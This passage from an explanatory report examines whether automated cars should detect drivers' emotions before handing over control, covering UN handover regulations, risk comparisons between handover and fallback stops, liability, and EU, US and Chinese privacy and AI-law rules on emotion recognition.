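The car also cannot refuse to hand over to a driver who wants control. The driver can override the automation by steering or braking firmly enough, or can switch it off. To prevent accidental takeovers, the force needed on the steering wheel may depend on whether the driver is looking at the road or mirrors. The car may delay switching off the automation during an emergency manoeuvre, but only until the risk of collision has passed. Delaying a handover therefore depends on the driver's cooperation, which an angry driver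 may not give.

The rules also limit how gradually a car can hand over control. When the automation switches off, the car must not automatically start another system that continuously steers or controls speed. This means it can't respond to an upset driver by automatically switching from Level 3 to ordinary lane-centring assistance. It may gradually reduce corrective steering support, and emergency braking stays on.

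The regulation's provisions on transition demands, driver availability and driver attentiveness concern whether the driver is present, awake and looking in the right direction, and none of them mentions emotion. The general duty to allow "sufficient time" could give a carmaker a reason to warn upset drivers earlier, but it doesn't require the car to detect their emotions.

### The rules adopted in June 2026

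On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted broader rules for automated driving. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the rules take two legal forms with the same technical requirements. One is a global technical regulation, which countries must write into their own law. The other is UN Regulation 185, under which countries would recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

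The rules separate systems that need a "fallback user", someone who must take over on request, from those that don't. According to AUTOCRYPT, a system that needs one must check that the person is ready before transferring control. If nobody is available or the person doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", meaning a safe, controlled state.

The readiness check includes where the person is looking. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a proposal from Canada, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and a European road-safety group. The proposal would have the user look at "the driving task relevant area". Under its guidance, this area includes the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. The user may need to look at only one of these zones in some situations and several in others. The working group accepted the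 proposal.

The AUTOCRYPT and GlobalAutoRegs summaries don't mention emotion in their descriptions of the readiness check, though they could leave out details of the full text. A gaze check would miss most upset drivers anyway, because someone can look at the windscreen and both mirrors while thinking only about what upset them.

Carmakers may still be able to include emotion. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), a Japanese official explained that the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on safety management, monitoring of cars in use and a "safety case", a carmaker's argument, with evidence, that its system is safe. A carmaker could in principle include emotion sensing in that argument, but it would have to show that the sensing worked, which is difficult with drivers the software has never recorded.

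GlobalAutoRegs describes another proposal, draft guidance that would let a car use ambient lighting or a change of dashboard colour to give users continuous information that helps them take over. If the same lights also changed colour to calm the driver, the driver might not know what a change meant.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force, despite the vote in June. The United Nations (2026) still called it a draft in a notice dated 30 July. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the countries and other parties to the underlying treaty object within six months, that is, by 30 January 2027. It would take effect the same day it was adopted, except for parties that had objected or given notice that they would not yet apply it.

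UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the new rules should enter into force in about a month, but that timing does not match the procedure for Regulation 185. Until the procedure is complete, a carmaker cannot use the regulation to get a car approved. The text may also change soon, because GlobalAutoRegs lists plans for at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

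### Seven seconds and three minutes

At 100 km/h, a car travels about 194 metres in seven seconds. One cycle of the breathing exercise that Susindar and Ferris tested takes ten seconds, so a driver could not finish one before reaching an obstacle seven seconds away. The driver would also need that time to look up, find a gap and steer. The car should clearly ask the driver to take over, without mentioning their feelings.

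An exit 5 km ahead is three minutes away at the same speed. If the driver reads the message about their parent at that point, the car might use those three minutes as follows.

| Time since the message | Distance to the exit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5,000 m | The driver reads the message |
| 20 s | 4,440 m | The car has enough sensor data to estimate distress and offers a prompt |
| 120 s | 1,670 m | The prompt ends, and the car announces the exit and describes the traffic |
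| 150 s | 830 m | The car issues the takeover request |
| 153 s | 750 m | The driver takes control |
| 166 s | 374 m | Latest point for a request under Regulation 157, with braking at 4 m/s² |
| 180 s | 0 m | The car reaches the exit |

This plan leaves 100 seconds for the prompt, enough for ten slow breaths or a short conversation. It also gives the driver half a minute to look around before the request and another half a minute before the exit. The car could gain 16 seconds by waiting until the latest permitted point, but the driver would then have to take over and move into the exit lane within about 370 metres. A driver who is already distressed probably needs those seconds more for driving than for another breath or two.

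The plan also assumes that the car detects the distress within 20 seconds. If detection took a minute, the prompt would have to fit into the remaining 60 seconds. If the message arrived only 1 km, or 36 seconds, before the exit, there would be no useful time for a prompt.

### How quickly emotions fade

Simulator experiments give only a rough idea of how much a driver's distress would ease in three minutes. In the cabin-lighting experiment, angry expressions faded in about 17 seconds even without the lights, but feelings can last longer than expressions. Reported anger also faded without help in the experiments by Braun and colleagues and by Zieger and colleagues, though neither shows how much of this happened in the first three minutes.

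Physical arousal can outlast the emotion, as it did in *Detecting sources of anger in automated driving*. A driver might therefore sincerely say they felt calm while their pulse was still high. A car that waited for the pulse to settle could delay a handover much longer than one that asked the driver.

These experiments used remembered events, brief provocations or videos to induce emotions. A driver irritated by another car cutting in may be in a similar state, and three minutes could well be enough for the irritation to pass, with or without a prompt.

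News that a parent is in hospital is different because the cause of the distress continues. The driver may still be worried hours later, and each new message could add to the worry. A hundred seconds might give them time to slow their breathing or decide whom to call, but it is unlikely to remove the distress. The car could use some of that time to help the driver prepare to drive while upset.

Driving on to a later exit may not help much either. If the next exit were 10 km further on, the car could delay the handover by six minutes at 100 km/h, but it might also take the driver away from the hospital. A driver in a hurry to get there would probably become more upset or take the wheel.

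## When is it safer for the car to keep control?

Keeping control is safer only if what the car would do instead is less dangerous than handing over to an upset driver. On a motorway, the car may have to stop next to fast traffic, which is probably more dangerous than handing over to most upset drivers. Keeping control makes more sense when the car can continue driving itself or reach a place built for stopping.

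### Comparing the two risks

Suppose an automated car is nearing the end of the stretch of road where it can drive itself. Let *q* be the probability that the driver is upset, meaning impaired by emotion. Let *Hc* be the expected harm from handing over to a calm driver, *Hu* the expected harm from handing over to an upset one, and *Hf* the expected harm if the car uses its fallback instead. Expected harm is the chance of each possible crash multiplied by its severity, added up for everyone on the road.

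The expected harm of handing over is (1 − *q*)*Hc* + *qHu*, and the car should keep control if *Hf* is lower than that. As long as a calm driver is safer than an upset one, this is the same as

*q* > (*Hf* − *Hc*) / (*Hu* − *Hc*).

A fairly good detector may not be good enough, because most of its alarms can be false. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 drivers about to take over are upset. The detector catches 80 per cent of them, which is 40, but also raises false alarms for 10 per cent of the 950 calm drivers, which is 95. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 per cent, are right.

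If the harm is 1 when a calm driver takes over, 3 when an upset driver does, and 2 when the car uses its fallback, the car should keep control only if the probability that the driver is upset is above (2 − 1)/(3 − 1), or 50 per cent. The probability after an alarm is lower than that, so the car should still hand over. With a safer fallback whose harm is only 1.2, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, and the car should keep control after an alarm.

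Always handing control to these 1,000 drivers would cause 1,100 units of harm. If the car kept control after every alarm, the total would rise to 1,155 with the riskier fallback and fall to 1,047 with the safer one. So even with the safer fallback, the detector would prevent only about 5 per cent of the harm.

The riskier fallback would be justified only if the detector's false-alarm rate were below about 4 per cent. The stress detector that Gül and colleagues tested on new drivers had a much higher rate. At its error rates, only about one alarm in five would be correct if 5 per cent of drivers were stressed.

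The example also assumes that every upset person drives worse. If emotion impaired only half of them, an alarm would mean a 15 per cent chance of impairment, which is still high enough to justify the safer fallback but far too low to justify the riskier one.

*Hu* matters just as much, and nobody has measured it for takeovers. This table keeps the harm from a calm driver at 1.

| Harm from an upset driver | Threshold if the fallback's harm is 2 | Threshold if the fallback's harm is 1.2 |
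|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Never keep control | 40% |
| 3 | 50% | 10% |
| 9.8 | 11% | 2% |

With a harm of 1.5, an upset driver is safer than the riskier fallback, so the car should not use that fallback even if its detector is perfect. The figure of 9.8 is the crash ratio for visible emotion in ordinary driving, and it is based on few crashes. Simulator experiments suggest that upset drivers handle takeovers somewhat worse, but they don't measure how many more people would be hurt.

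### How dangerous is a stop?

Engineers call the state a car reaches after its fallback a minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin explain in *Automated vehicles* (2026) that this is only the least risky state available at the time and is not necessarily safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a car that brakes to a halt without analysing its surroundings is not performing a minimal risk manoeuvre.

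The danger of stopping depends mainly on where the car stops. García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues rank the options in *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles*, based on a British Standards Institution report. Designated parking areas are the safest, followed by lay-bys and then hard shoulders. Blocking a traffic lane is the most dangerous. A car on the hard shoulder is still close to passing traffic, and some shoulders are too narrow to hold a whole car.

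Under UN Regulation 157, a Level 3 system may operate above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during its fallback. A car using the system above that speed should therefore be able to reach a hard shoulder if there is one and traffic allows. If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop on the lane marking.

On England's motorways and major A-roads, collisions with stopped vehicles are uncommon but severe. According to National Highways' *Road Safety Performance Overview 2024*, they made up 4.1 per cent of injury collisions on these roads from 2020 to 2024 but caused 7.2 per cent of deaths and serious injuries. Its rates for conventional motorways, which have a hard shoulder, imply about 60 deaths or serious injuries per 100 collisions with stopped vehicles, compared with about 28 per 100 other injury collisions.

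The lack of a hard shoulder seems to make collisions with stopped vehicles more common. "All-lane-running" motorways, where traffic uses the former shoulder as a permanent lane, had 0.22 injury collisions with stopped vehicles per 100 million vehicle miles, compared with 0.17 on conventional motorways. National Highways found strong evidence that the difference was not due to chance.

The AA (2019), a British motoring organisation, cites an earlier hazard log in which the same road operator assumed that the risk from vehicles stopping in a running lane at quiet times was 216 per cent higher on all-lane-running motorways than on the older design. The AA takes this to mean that such a stop is more than three times as dangerous. However, part of the increase may come from more vehicles having to stop in a lane when there is no shoulder.

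*Frequency and cost of crashes, fatalities, and injuries involving disabled vehicles* (Spicer, Bahouth and colleagues, 2021) used two federal crash databases to study US crashes. AASHTO Journal's *Study* reports their estimate of 566 deaths and 14,371 injuries a year in crashes where a disabled vehicle was probably hard to see. The full toll may be higher because crash databases miss some cases. In earlier research, some cases were not coded as linked to a disabled vehicle or any kind of traffic incident, according to AAA Foundation's *Project Synopsis Roadside Fatalities* (2026).

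### A rough comparison with an upset driver

The English rates are per mile of traffic, so they don't give the risk of a single stop. If vehicles on conventional motorways stopped once every 100,000 miles (an invented figure), there would be 1,000 stops and 0.17 collisions per 100 million miles, or about one collision for every 5,900 stops.

Other injury collisions on these motorways happen 4.5 times per 100 million miles. If an upset driver has 9.8 times the usual risk and drives ten miles, the extra risk of a collision is about one in 250,000. The stop would therefore be more than 40 times as likely to end in a collision, and that collision would probably be worse.

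The estimate is crude because it leaves out the takeover itself, when an upset driver's extra risk may be greatest, and because some of the stopped vehicles may have been queueing. But vehicles would have to stop about once every 2,300 miles for the two risks to be equal, so an unplanned stop beside a motorway is probably more dangerous than handing over to most upset drivers.

### Safer ways to keep control

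Emergency areas and radar that detects stopped vehicles can make stopping on a motorway less dangerous. The Office of Rail and Road's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026) reports that National Highways has added 151 emergency areas to all-lane-running motorways. In 2025 tests, roadside radar on these motorways detected 85 per cent of stopped vehicles and took 16.2 seconds on average. A following car at 70 mph travels about 500 metres in that time, so the first few drivers to arrive would get no warning from the system.

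García and colleagues propose two kinds of stopping place for automated vehicles. An emergency refuge lane would run alongside the hard shoulder and hold several vehicles. A "safe harbour" would be a parking area away from the main carriageway, usually at an interchange. A car with a serious fault might be unable to reach one, but if the driver's emotion is the only problem, the automation still works and the car can choose where to stop.

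Level 3 cars would benefit less from safe harbours, which are designed for Level 4 cars. A car whose automation ends at the motorway exit cannot drive itself up the ramp to a parking area. An emergency area next to the carriageway would be easier to reach.

If the car drives on to a later exit, it avoids a roadside stop. The main risk is then that the automation crashes on the extra stretch of road, so a harm close to the 1.2 in the example is more plausible than it is for a roadside stop.

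### The driver still has to drive later

If the car keeps control, it usually only postpones the takeover. After a Level 3 car has stopped, its automation switches off, and the driver must move the car manually. An upset driver would have to accelerate from the hard shoulder into motorway traffic, which is probably harder than taking over at speed. Kröger and Brettin found that regulations and standards contain little about how a car should get moving again after a fallback stop.

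The fallback therefore reduces the harm from emotion only if the driver recovers in the meantime. Let *E* be the extra harm from stopping or driving on, and let *r* be the share of upset drivers who have recovered by the time they take the wheel. If the later takeover is otherwise as risky as the original one, the car should keep control when

*q* > *E* / [*r*(*Hu* − *Hc*)].

If every upset driver recovers, *r* is 1 and this rule matches the first. If only half do, the threshold doubles, from 10 to 20 per cent for the safer fallback and from 50 to 100 per cent for the riskier one. With alarms that are right 30 per cent of the time, even the safer fallback is worthwhile only if at least a third of upset drivers recover. That recovery rate is more plausible for drivers irritated at another motorist than for drivers distressed about a parent in hospital.

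### When the driver demands control

A driver may demand control before the car offers it. In *Exploring driving anger-caused impairment of takeover performance among professional taxi drivers*, angry participants were more likely to switch the automation off when they had the choice. A demand for control is therefore weak evidence of anger, and the car could use it to update its estimate of the driver's emotional state.

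Suppose that upset drivers are twice as likely as calm ones to demand control (another invented figure). A demand that follows an alarm would then raise the probability that the driver is upset from 30 to 46 per cent. In the first version of the rule, this probability is still below the threshold for the riskier fallback but well above the threshold for the safer one. However, a driver who fights the refusal could make the safer fallback more dangerous. If its harm rose from 1.2 to 2, the threshold would return to 50 per cent, so the car should hand over control.

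Drivers can also have good reasons to take over. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) quotes Tesla users who switched off the car's driver assistance because its odd behaviour was annoying people behind them. One called road rage "the second biggest risk". A camera might detect such a driver's irritation when the problem is the software. If the car then refused to hand over control, the software would keep driving even though the human would drive better.

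Regulation 157 would not allow the car to refuse a driver control based on emotion, because the driver can override the automation. The one relevant exception lets the car reduce or suppress an input that would create an imminent risk of collision, meaning a collision that braking at less than 5 m/s² could not avoid. The car could therefore resist if a furious driver steered towards a lorry, but it could not stop that driver from steering into an empty lane.

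More highly automated cars might have more freedom to refuse a driver's takeover. Karakaya (2024), in *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, points out that SAE's definitions allow makers to design Level 4 and 5 systems that block takeovers to reduce the risk of a crash. By contrast, a framework from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute describes continuous automation as something the driver can always override.

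### Should a car be able to refuse?

Protecting other people is the main reason to refuse a handover. Passengers, cyclists and other motorists have no say in whether an enraged person takes the wheel. But if the car keeps control and then stops in traffic, that also puts them at risk, along with the people who come to help. In the first example, seven in ten refusals after an alarm would affect drivers who weren't upset.

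Opponents of letting the car refuse to hand over control can argue that the driver should decide. Traffic law generally judges how people drive, and it sets no limit for anger like the one for alcohol. The driver may also know things the car doesn't, such as why the journey is urgent. A defender of refusal could reply that the driver's authority is already limited, since a car may suppress steering that would cause a crash. But in that case the car responds to a danger its sensors can measure directly, while a refusal based on emotion depends on an uncertain prediction.

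Refusing to hand over control could also make an angry driver angrier, and someone who has just been refused seems particularly likely to grab the wheel. In Karakaya's studies, drivers intervened during the fallback mainly because they preferred a different manoeuvre from the car's. He considers an intervention especially critical once the car has begun its manoeuvre, because the driver and the car may steer in opposite directions.

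A milder response might avoid this conflict. The car could explain the risk and ask the driver to confirm the request, perhaps with a second press of the button. Regulation 157 mentions a double press as a way to prevent accidental deactivation. Or the car could hand over control and help the driver take over safely. Karakaya found that giving drivers information about traffic in neighbouring lanes to support their decisions could reduce the risk of a collision in some circumstances. Neither approach would stop a determined driver, and it is unknown whether a confirmation step would calm an angry one.

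Drivers might also learn to hide their emotions. If the car can keep control because a driver scowls, some drivers will keep a neutral expression or cover the camera. If this cut the share of upset drivers detected from 80 to 40 per cent while false alarms stayed the same, only 17 per cent of alarms would be correct, and the detector would miss 30 of the 50 upset drivers instead of ten.

Holding anger in may be safer than letting it out. *Expressing Anger Is More Dangerous than Feeling Angry when Driving* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2016) bases the conclusion in its title on questionnaires about drivers' anger and behaviour. But a driver can hide anger from a camera and still express it with the accelerator. In the laboratory experiments on suppression, keeping a straight face also made people remember less, so hiding an emotion may itself take up attention.

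### Who is liable?

A carmaker that withholds control may have to accept responsibility for the consequences. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving. By that principle, a driver who asked for control and was refused should not be to blame if the car stopped and another vehicle hit it. This is the federation's position, and a court could decide differently.

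The Department for Transport's *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)* (2020) explains that stopping on a motorway carriageway in Britain is an offence, with exceptions that include breakdowns, accidents, illness and other emergencies. A driver's severe distress might count as an emergency, but ordinary anger probably would not.

In 2020 the department proposed protecting drivers from prosecution if their car stopped without justification. It wanted drivers who ignored a takeover request to remain liable, so that they had a reason to respond. A driver whose car refused them control would not clearly belong to either group, because they were willing to drive and the car stopped deliberately.

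If the car refused to let the driver take over, investigators could at least establish this from its data recorder. The Department for Transport lists the events that the recorder must store under Regulation 157, including takeover requests, minimal risk manoeuvres and any suppression of the driver's input. The list does not include the driver's emotion.

Handing over could also make the carmaker liable. If a car detected severe distress but handed over anyway, and the driver then crashed, an injured person might argue that the car should have kept control. This risk could discourage carmakers from detecting emotion, or lead them to make cars that refuse handovers too often. Regulators could reduce both problems by approving a distress threshold in advance and protecting carmakers that follow it from liability. But nobody has good estimates of the harm from upset drivers and from the fallback,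 which regulators would need to set the threshold.

### Comparison with alcohol and sudden illness

Letting a car intervene is easier to justify for alcohol than for emotion, because alcohol's effect on driving is well established and alcohol can be measured directly. An alcohol interlock measures the alcohol in a driver's breath and prevents the engine from starting if the reading is above a set limit, but there is no equivalent test for emotion.

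The alcohol interlock also has a much safer fallback, because the car stays parked. This is less dangerous than a trip with even a calm driver, so the main drawbacks are inconvenience and occasionally stranding someone who is sober. If the interlock instead stopped a car already on a motorway, it would risk a collision from behind, as would stopping a car because of the driver's emotions.

Sudden illness is more like the handover problem because it can happen at speed. Some cars can slow to a stop when the driver no longer responds. An unconscious person cannot drive, so stopping may be the better choice even when it is dangerous. As an example with invented numbers, if the expected harm is 1 when a healthy driver has control, 50 when an unconscious driver does, and 2 when the car stops itself, the car should stop if the chance that the driver is unconscious is above about 2 per cent.

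Designers can accept a cruder fallback for a driver who is ill than for one who is only upset, because an upset driver can still see and steer. The German framework that Karakaya describes includes functions that stop a car without a full picture of the traffic and rely on other road users to react. Using one on an upset driver would take control from that driver and give it to a system that may not detect what is behind the car.

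An unresponsive driver is also easier to identify than an upset one, because the takeover request serves as a test. A driver who has fainted will not answer it and will not object if the car keeps control. Most upset drivers do answer, often as quickly as calm ones. If a driver were too distressed to respond, the ordinary fallback would start without the car needing to detect emotion.

### If the car never needs a human driver

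A Level 4 car can bring itself to safety, but it may still need a person for part of a journey. A private car might drive itself on motorways and leave the last few miles to the driver. It would ask the driver to take over before the exit, as a Level 3 car does, but it could bring itself to safety if the driver didn't respond.

Such a car could wait in a safe parking place until its driver felt ready, if there were one within its operating area. It would then need little reason to keep control. The main remaining problem would be a driver who wanted to leave straight away. The arguments about refusing to hand over control would still apply, but the fallback would be less risky.

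If a car can complete every journey itself and has no controls for a driver, the passenger's emotions no longer affect how well it drives, but they may still affect safety in unusual cases. Kröger and Brettin list violent interventions and other incorrect behaviour by occupants among the reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, so a furious passenger might cause a stop.

If no driver could take over, the car's ability to stop safely would matter more. Connected Places Catapult, a British innovation organisation, expects evidence of this ability to be a vital part of the safety case for trials without a safety driver.

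Some of the risk of human error could move to a control centre, because many of these cars would rely on a remote operator to decide whether a stopped vehicle may rejoin traffic. Kröger and Brettin expect errors from operators who must suddenly deal with a complicated situation after a long quiet period, perhaps late in a shift and with incomplete data. In a car that relies on a remote operator, the operator's stress could matter more to safety than a passenger's.

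## What do privacy and AI law allow a car to do with a driver's emotions?

EU law allows a car to estimate its private owner's emotions, subject to data protection law and, from December 2027, to strict product rules. It bans such estimates when the driver is at work, unless they serve a medical or safety purpose. Different rules cover tiredness and distraction, and since July 2026 every new car in the EU has needed a system that tracks where the driver looks. The United States and China rely mostly on rules about the data.

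### What counts as emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The Act uses "biometric data" to cover more than the fingerprints and face scans that identify someone. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* include voice, gait, eye movements, typing rhythm, heartbeats and brain activity. Data from most of the sensors that researchers have tried in cars would therefore qualify.

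Written text is not biometric data, so a car that inferred distress from the driver's messages would fall outside the definition, although many drivers might find this more intrusive than a camera. A car that played a soothing remark whenever another vehicle cut in would also fall outside it, because it would infer nothing from the driver's body.

Fatigue falls outside the definition for a different reason. *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* on ai-act-law.eu, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, says that emotions include happiness, sadness, anger and shame, but not physical states such as pain or fatigue. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a car that tracks posture, facial expressions, eye closure and gaze to detect drowsiness or sudden illness, and may then alert the driver or take control and stop.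 This does not count as emotion recognition.

The same camera can therefore fall under different rules depending on what its software infers. Detecting a driver's frown counts as emotion recognition only if the software also infers an emotion from it, such as anger.

The Act's preamble justifies its caution about reading emotions partly by the weak science behind it. But *General Safety Regulation* (Huysamen, Collins and Wardle, 2021), a study for the Commission, found that technical limits also prevented continuous and reliable monitoring of drowsiness, so reliability cannot be the whole reason the Act exempts fatigue. Privacy may explain more of the difference in treatment, since a record of someone's anger or grief usually reveals more about them than a record of their tiredness.

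Stress is a borderline case because it is partly physical. In the Commission's view, the workplace ban covers measuring workers' anxiety from their stress levels, so a car's stress detector would probably count as emotion recognition. Software that predicts takeover time directly, without estimating an emotion, is more likely to fall outside the definition. But a carmaker could not avoid the rules just by renaming anger "takeover risk", because the Commission warns against using labels such as "attitude" to get around them.

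### Which duties apply in December 2026

| Rule in the AI Act | Who must comply | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work | Makers and professional users | In force since February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | Professional users | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for emotion recognition | Mainly makers | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
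| High-risk requirements for AI safety components in products | Mainly makers | Postponed to 2 August 2028; vehicle law covers most of this for cars |

Emotion recognition not covered by the ban is "high-risk", which brings duties on risk management, data quality, record keeping, human oversight and accuracy. A carmaker would have to state its detector's accuracy in the instructions, which could be awkward if the software works much less well on drivers it has not encountered before. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

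The postponement could last much longer for some cars. If a maker lawfully sells one unit of an AI system before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. An emotion detector launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years. Cars receive frequent software updates, so how long the exemption lasts will largely depend on which updates count as significant changes.

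It is also unclear which rules would govern a detector that helps to time handovers. Because it would be meant to prevent accidents, it could count as a "safety component", and the AI Act leaves most requirements for safety components in cars to vehicle law. But the Act separately classifies emotion recognition as high-risk, and the amended Act does not clearly settle which classification takes precedence when a car's system fits both. A detector that only chose music or lighting would not raise this problem, because the amended Act excludes convenience features from the definition of a safety function.

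The duty to inform is much simpler. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), by the time an emotion recognition system first analyses people, they must have been told that it is operating. A written notice, a standard icon or a spoken message would do. The duty covers everyone the system analyses, including children, so passengers might need a notice too if the car uses a cabin camera. The AI Act doesn't require the notice to explain why the system is there, though data protection law does. Giving notice doesn't make an otherwise unlawful system lawful.

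### A private owner, a lorry driver and a taxi driver

The workplace ban does not apply to a private owner on a family trip. The closest official example is a smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood from voice or heart rate and suggests ways to improve it. The Commission's draft classes the watch as high-risk even if only the wearer sees the results. A car that detects distress and suggests slow breathing does much the same thing, so its maker will probably have to meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027.

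The AI Act's duty to inform may have a gap for passengers in private cars. The duty falls on "deployers", meaning people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, but the Act excludes personal, non-professional use, so a private owner is not a deployer. The carmaker might be one if it decides how the system operates, for example by running it as an online service. But if the owner switches the system on and the data stay in the car, perhaps nobody has a duty under the Act to tell a passenger about the system.

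The system is probably illegal if a lorry driver's employer receives the emotional data. The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly and explicitly includes cars, so a lorry cab clearly qualifies. An employer may not use emotion recognition to judge a driver's performance, motivation or general wellbeing. The Commission also says that employers cannot use health or safety to justify general monitoring of workers' stress levels.

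The employer could try to rely on the safety exception. The Commission accepts that measuring stress or poor concentration may be justified when it poses a specific danger, such as when someone operates dangerous machines, and a loaded lorry is arguably a dangerous machine. But the use must be strictly necessary, and the employer must first consider less intrusive methods and may not use the data for anything else. An alert in the cab might pass this test, but a weekly report to the depot manager almost certainly wouldn't, because the manager doesn't need it to prevent a crash that day.

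The AI Act would let the same employer receive far more information about fatigue than about anger, although data protection and employment law would still limit what it could receive. The employer could also detect dangerous driving by monitoring speeding and harsh braking, without inferring emotion. These alternatives make it harder to argue that monitoring anger is necessary.

The best case for the exception is a taxi that uses the signal only to time handovers. The ban still applies in principle, even if the driver is self-employed, because the Commission's concept of a workplace includes self-employment. But the system's purpose is to protect life, and the car does not need to store or share the signal. Another part of the preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the exception as covering systems sold "strictly for medical or safety reasons". A system that also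 suggested restaurants to sad drivers would fall outside the exception.

The difficulty would be proving that detecting emotion is necessary. No published experiment shows that timing a handover by the driver's emotion prevents crashes, and the car could give every driver more notice without detecting emotion at all. A regulator might therefore accept crash prevention as a purpose but reject emotion detection as the method. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) calls the scope of the ban's exceptions "not entirely straightforward", and it is unclear whether they would cover the taxi.

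If the taxi driver gets work through an app, the EU directive on platform work may also apply. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt it into national law. It bars digital labour platforms from using automated systems to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state. Keeping the signal in the car would probably not breach this rule, but sending it to the ride-hailing company would.

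A carmaker that sells the same model to families, haulage firms and taxi drivers might have to disable emotion detection in vehicles for professional use, or limit it there to what qualifies as a safety function.

### The cameras that new European cars must have

On 7 July 2026 the EU extended its requirement for an Advanced Driver Distraction Warning system to all new cars and vans. Carscoops' *Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face* reports that the system uses infrared sensors to follow the driver's head and eyes. It must warn a driver who looks too long at the lower part of the cabin, which includes the dashboard, the central screen and usually a phone in the driver's lap. The limit is six seconds at 20 to 50 km/h and 3.5 seconds at higher speeds.

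The system only needs to track where the driver is looking, so this is not emotion detection. It would warn a driver who looks away to choose a song, whatever their mood, but not one who is crying while watching the road.

The underlying EU regulation requires the warning system to work as a closed loop, using the data only for its own warnings. The system may not record continuously or keep more data than it needs, and it must delete the data immediately after processing. Third parties may not have access to the data at any time, so an insurer cannot lawfully obtain a record of the driver's glances from the system.

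These limits may be hard to enforce, because a driver has no easy way to check what a camera sends. Carscoops cites a report that Volvo acknowledged processing driver-monitoring data on external cloud servers, and privacy advocates complain that no independent body audits compliance.

A carmaker could still save money on emotion detection by adding software to a camera that is already in the car. The closed-loop rule should prevent the carmaker from reusing the data collected for distraction warnings, so emotion detection would need its own legal justification. But a buyer could not tell which functions were running by looking at the camera.

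Rules for Level 3 cars, such as UN Regulation 157, likewise concentrate on whether the driver is present, awake and attentive. Huysamen and colleagues recommended that cars at Levels 3 and 4 monitor the driver's presence, wakefulness, attentiveness, secondary tasks and sudden sickness. They wanted the car to ensure that the driver was "available, ready, willing and able" to take over. An enraged driver could arguably be unable to do so, but the researchers did not propose monitoring emotion.

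### What Euro NCAP rewards

Euro NCAP awards safety stars to new cars in Europe. Carmakers design for its tests because the stars help sell cars, although Euro NCAP has no legal power to require anything. Its 2026 ratings give credit for continuous eye and head tracking, and for detecting distraction, drowsiness, impairment and unresponsive drivers.

Euro NCAP can give a car more credit for adapting its assistance to the driver's state, for instance by warning a distracted driver of a collision earlier. Du and colleagues similarly propose that the car change its behaviour after assessing the driver. But Euro NCAP does not reward cars for detecting anger or sadness, so its ratings give carmakers little reason to add emotion sensing.

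### When emotional data are sensitive data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies alongside the AI Act but defines biometric data more narrowly, covering only data that allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. If software infers anger from a video without recognising whose face it is, the video might therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

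The GDPR gives special protection to health data and to biometric data used to identify people. A company needs explicit consent or another specific justification to process either. Heart readings that reveal an irregular heartbeat are health data. A record of one angry moment at a junction probably isn't, but months of readings that suggest depression or an anxiety disorder could be. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data which reveal sensitive information only indirectly can also qualify for special protection.

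The GDPR's ordinary rules apply even to data without special protection. A company must have a lawful reason to process the data, collect no more than it needs and not reuse them for an incompatible purpose. A carmaker that collected distress readings to time handovers could not simply pass them to its marketing department.

Consent must also be freely given. An employee can rarely refuse an employer freely, so consent is a weak basis for monitoring a lorry driver. A private buyer has more choice, but that choice is less free if the carmaker disables automated driving for anyone who refuses emotion sensing. The buyer also cannot consent for a friend who borrows the car.

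### The United States and China

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting voiceprints or scans of face geometry, and people can sue over violations. Whether the law covers an emotion detector would depend on whether the software creates such a scan or only detects passing expressions.

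Federal law focuses more on impaired driving. In 2021 Congress told the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, to require technology in new cars that detects impaired drivers or excess alcohol. The mandate is aimed mainly at drunk driving and does not mention emotion. NHTSA missed its November 2024 deadline for a final rule, so Carscoops's prediction that driver monitoring will be compulsory by 2027 should be treated with caution.

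China deals more directly with data from cars, in provisional rules in force since October 2021. Companies may collect biometric data such as faces, voiceprints and heart rhythms only to improve driving safety and only when there is sufficient need. A carmaker could try to justify sensing distress before a handover on this basis, but it would have more trouble justifying a system that reads the driver's face to choose a song. The rules also encourage companies to process data inside the car and to leave collection off by default on each trip.

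China's general privacy law also requires separate consent to process sensitive personal information, including biometric and health data. The European and Chinese rules both favour safety over comfort, but the EU makes safety an exception to a ban that applies only at work, while China applies its safety test to private drivers too.

### Who else could use the data?

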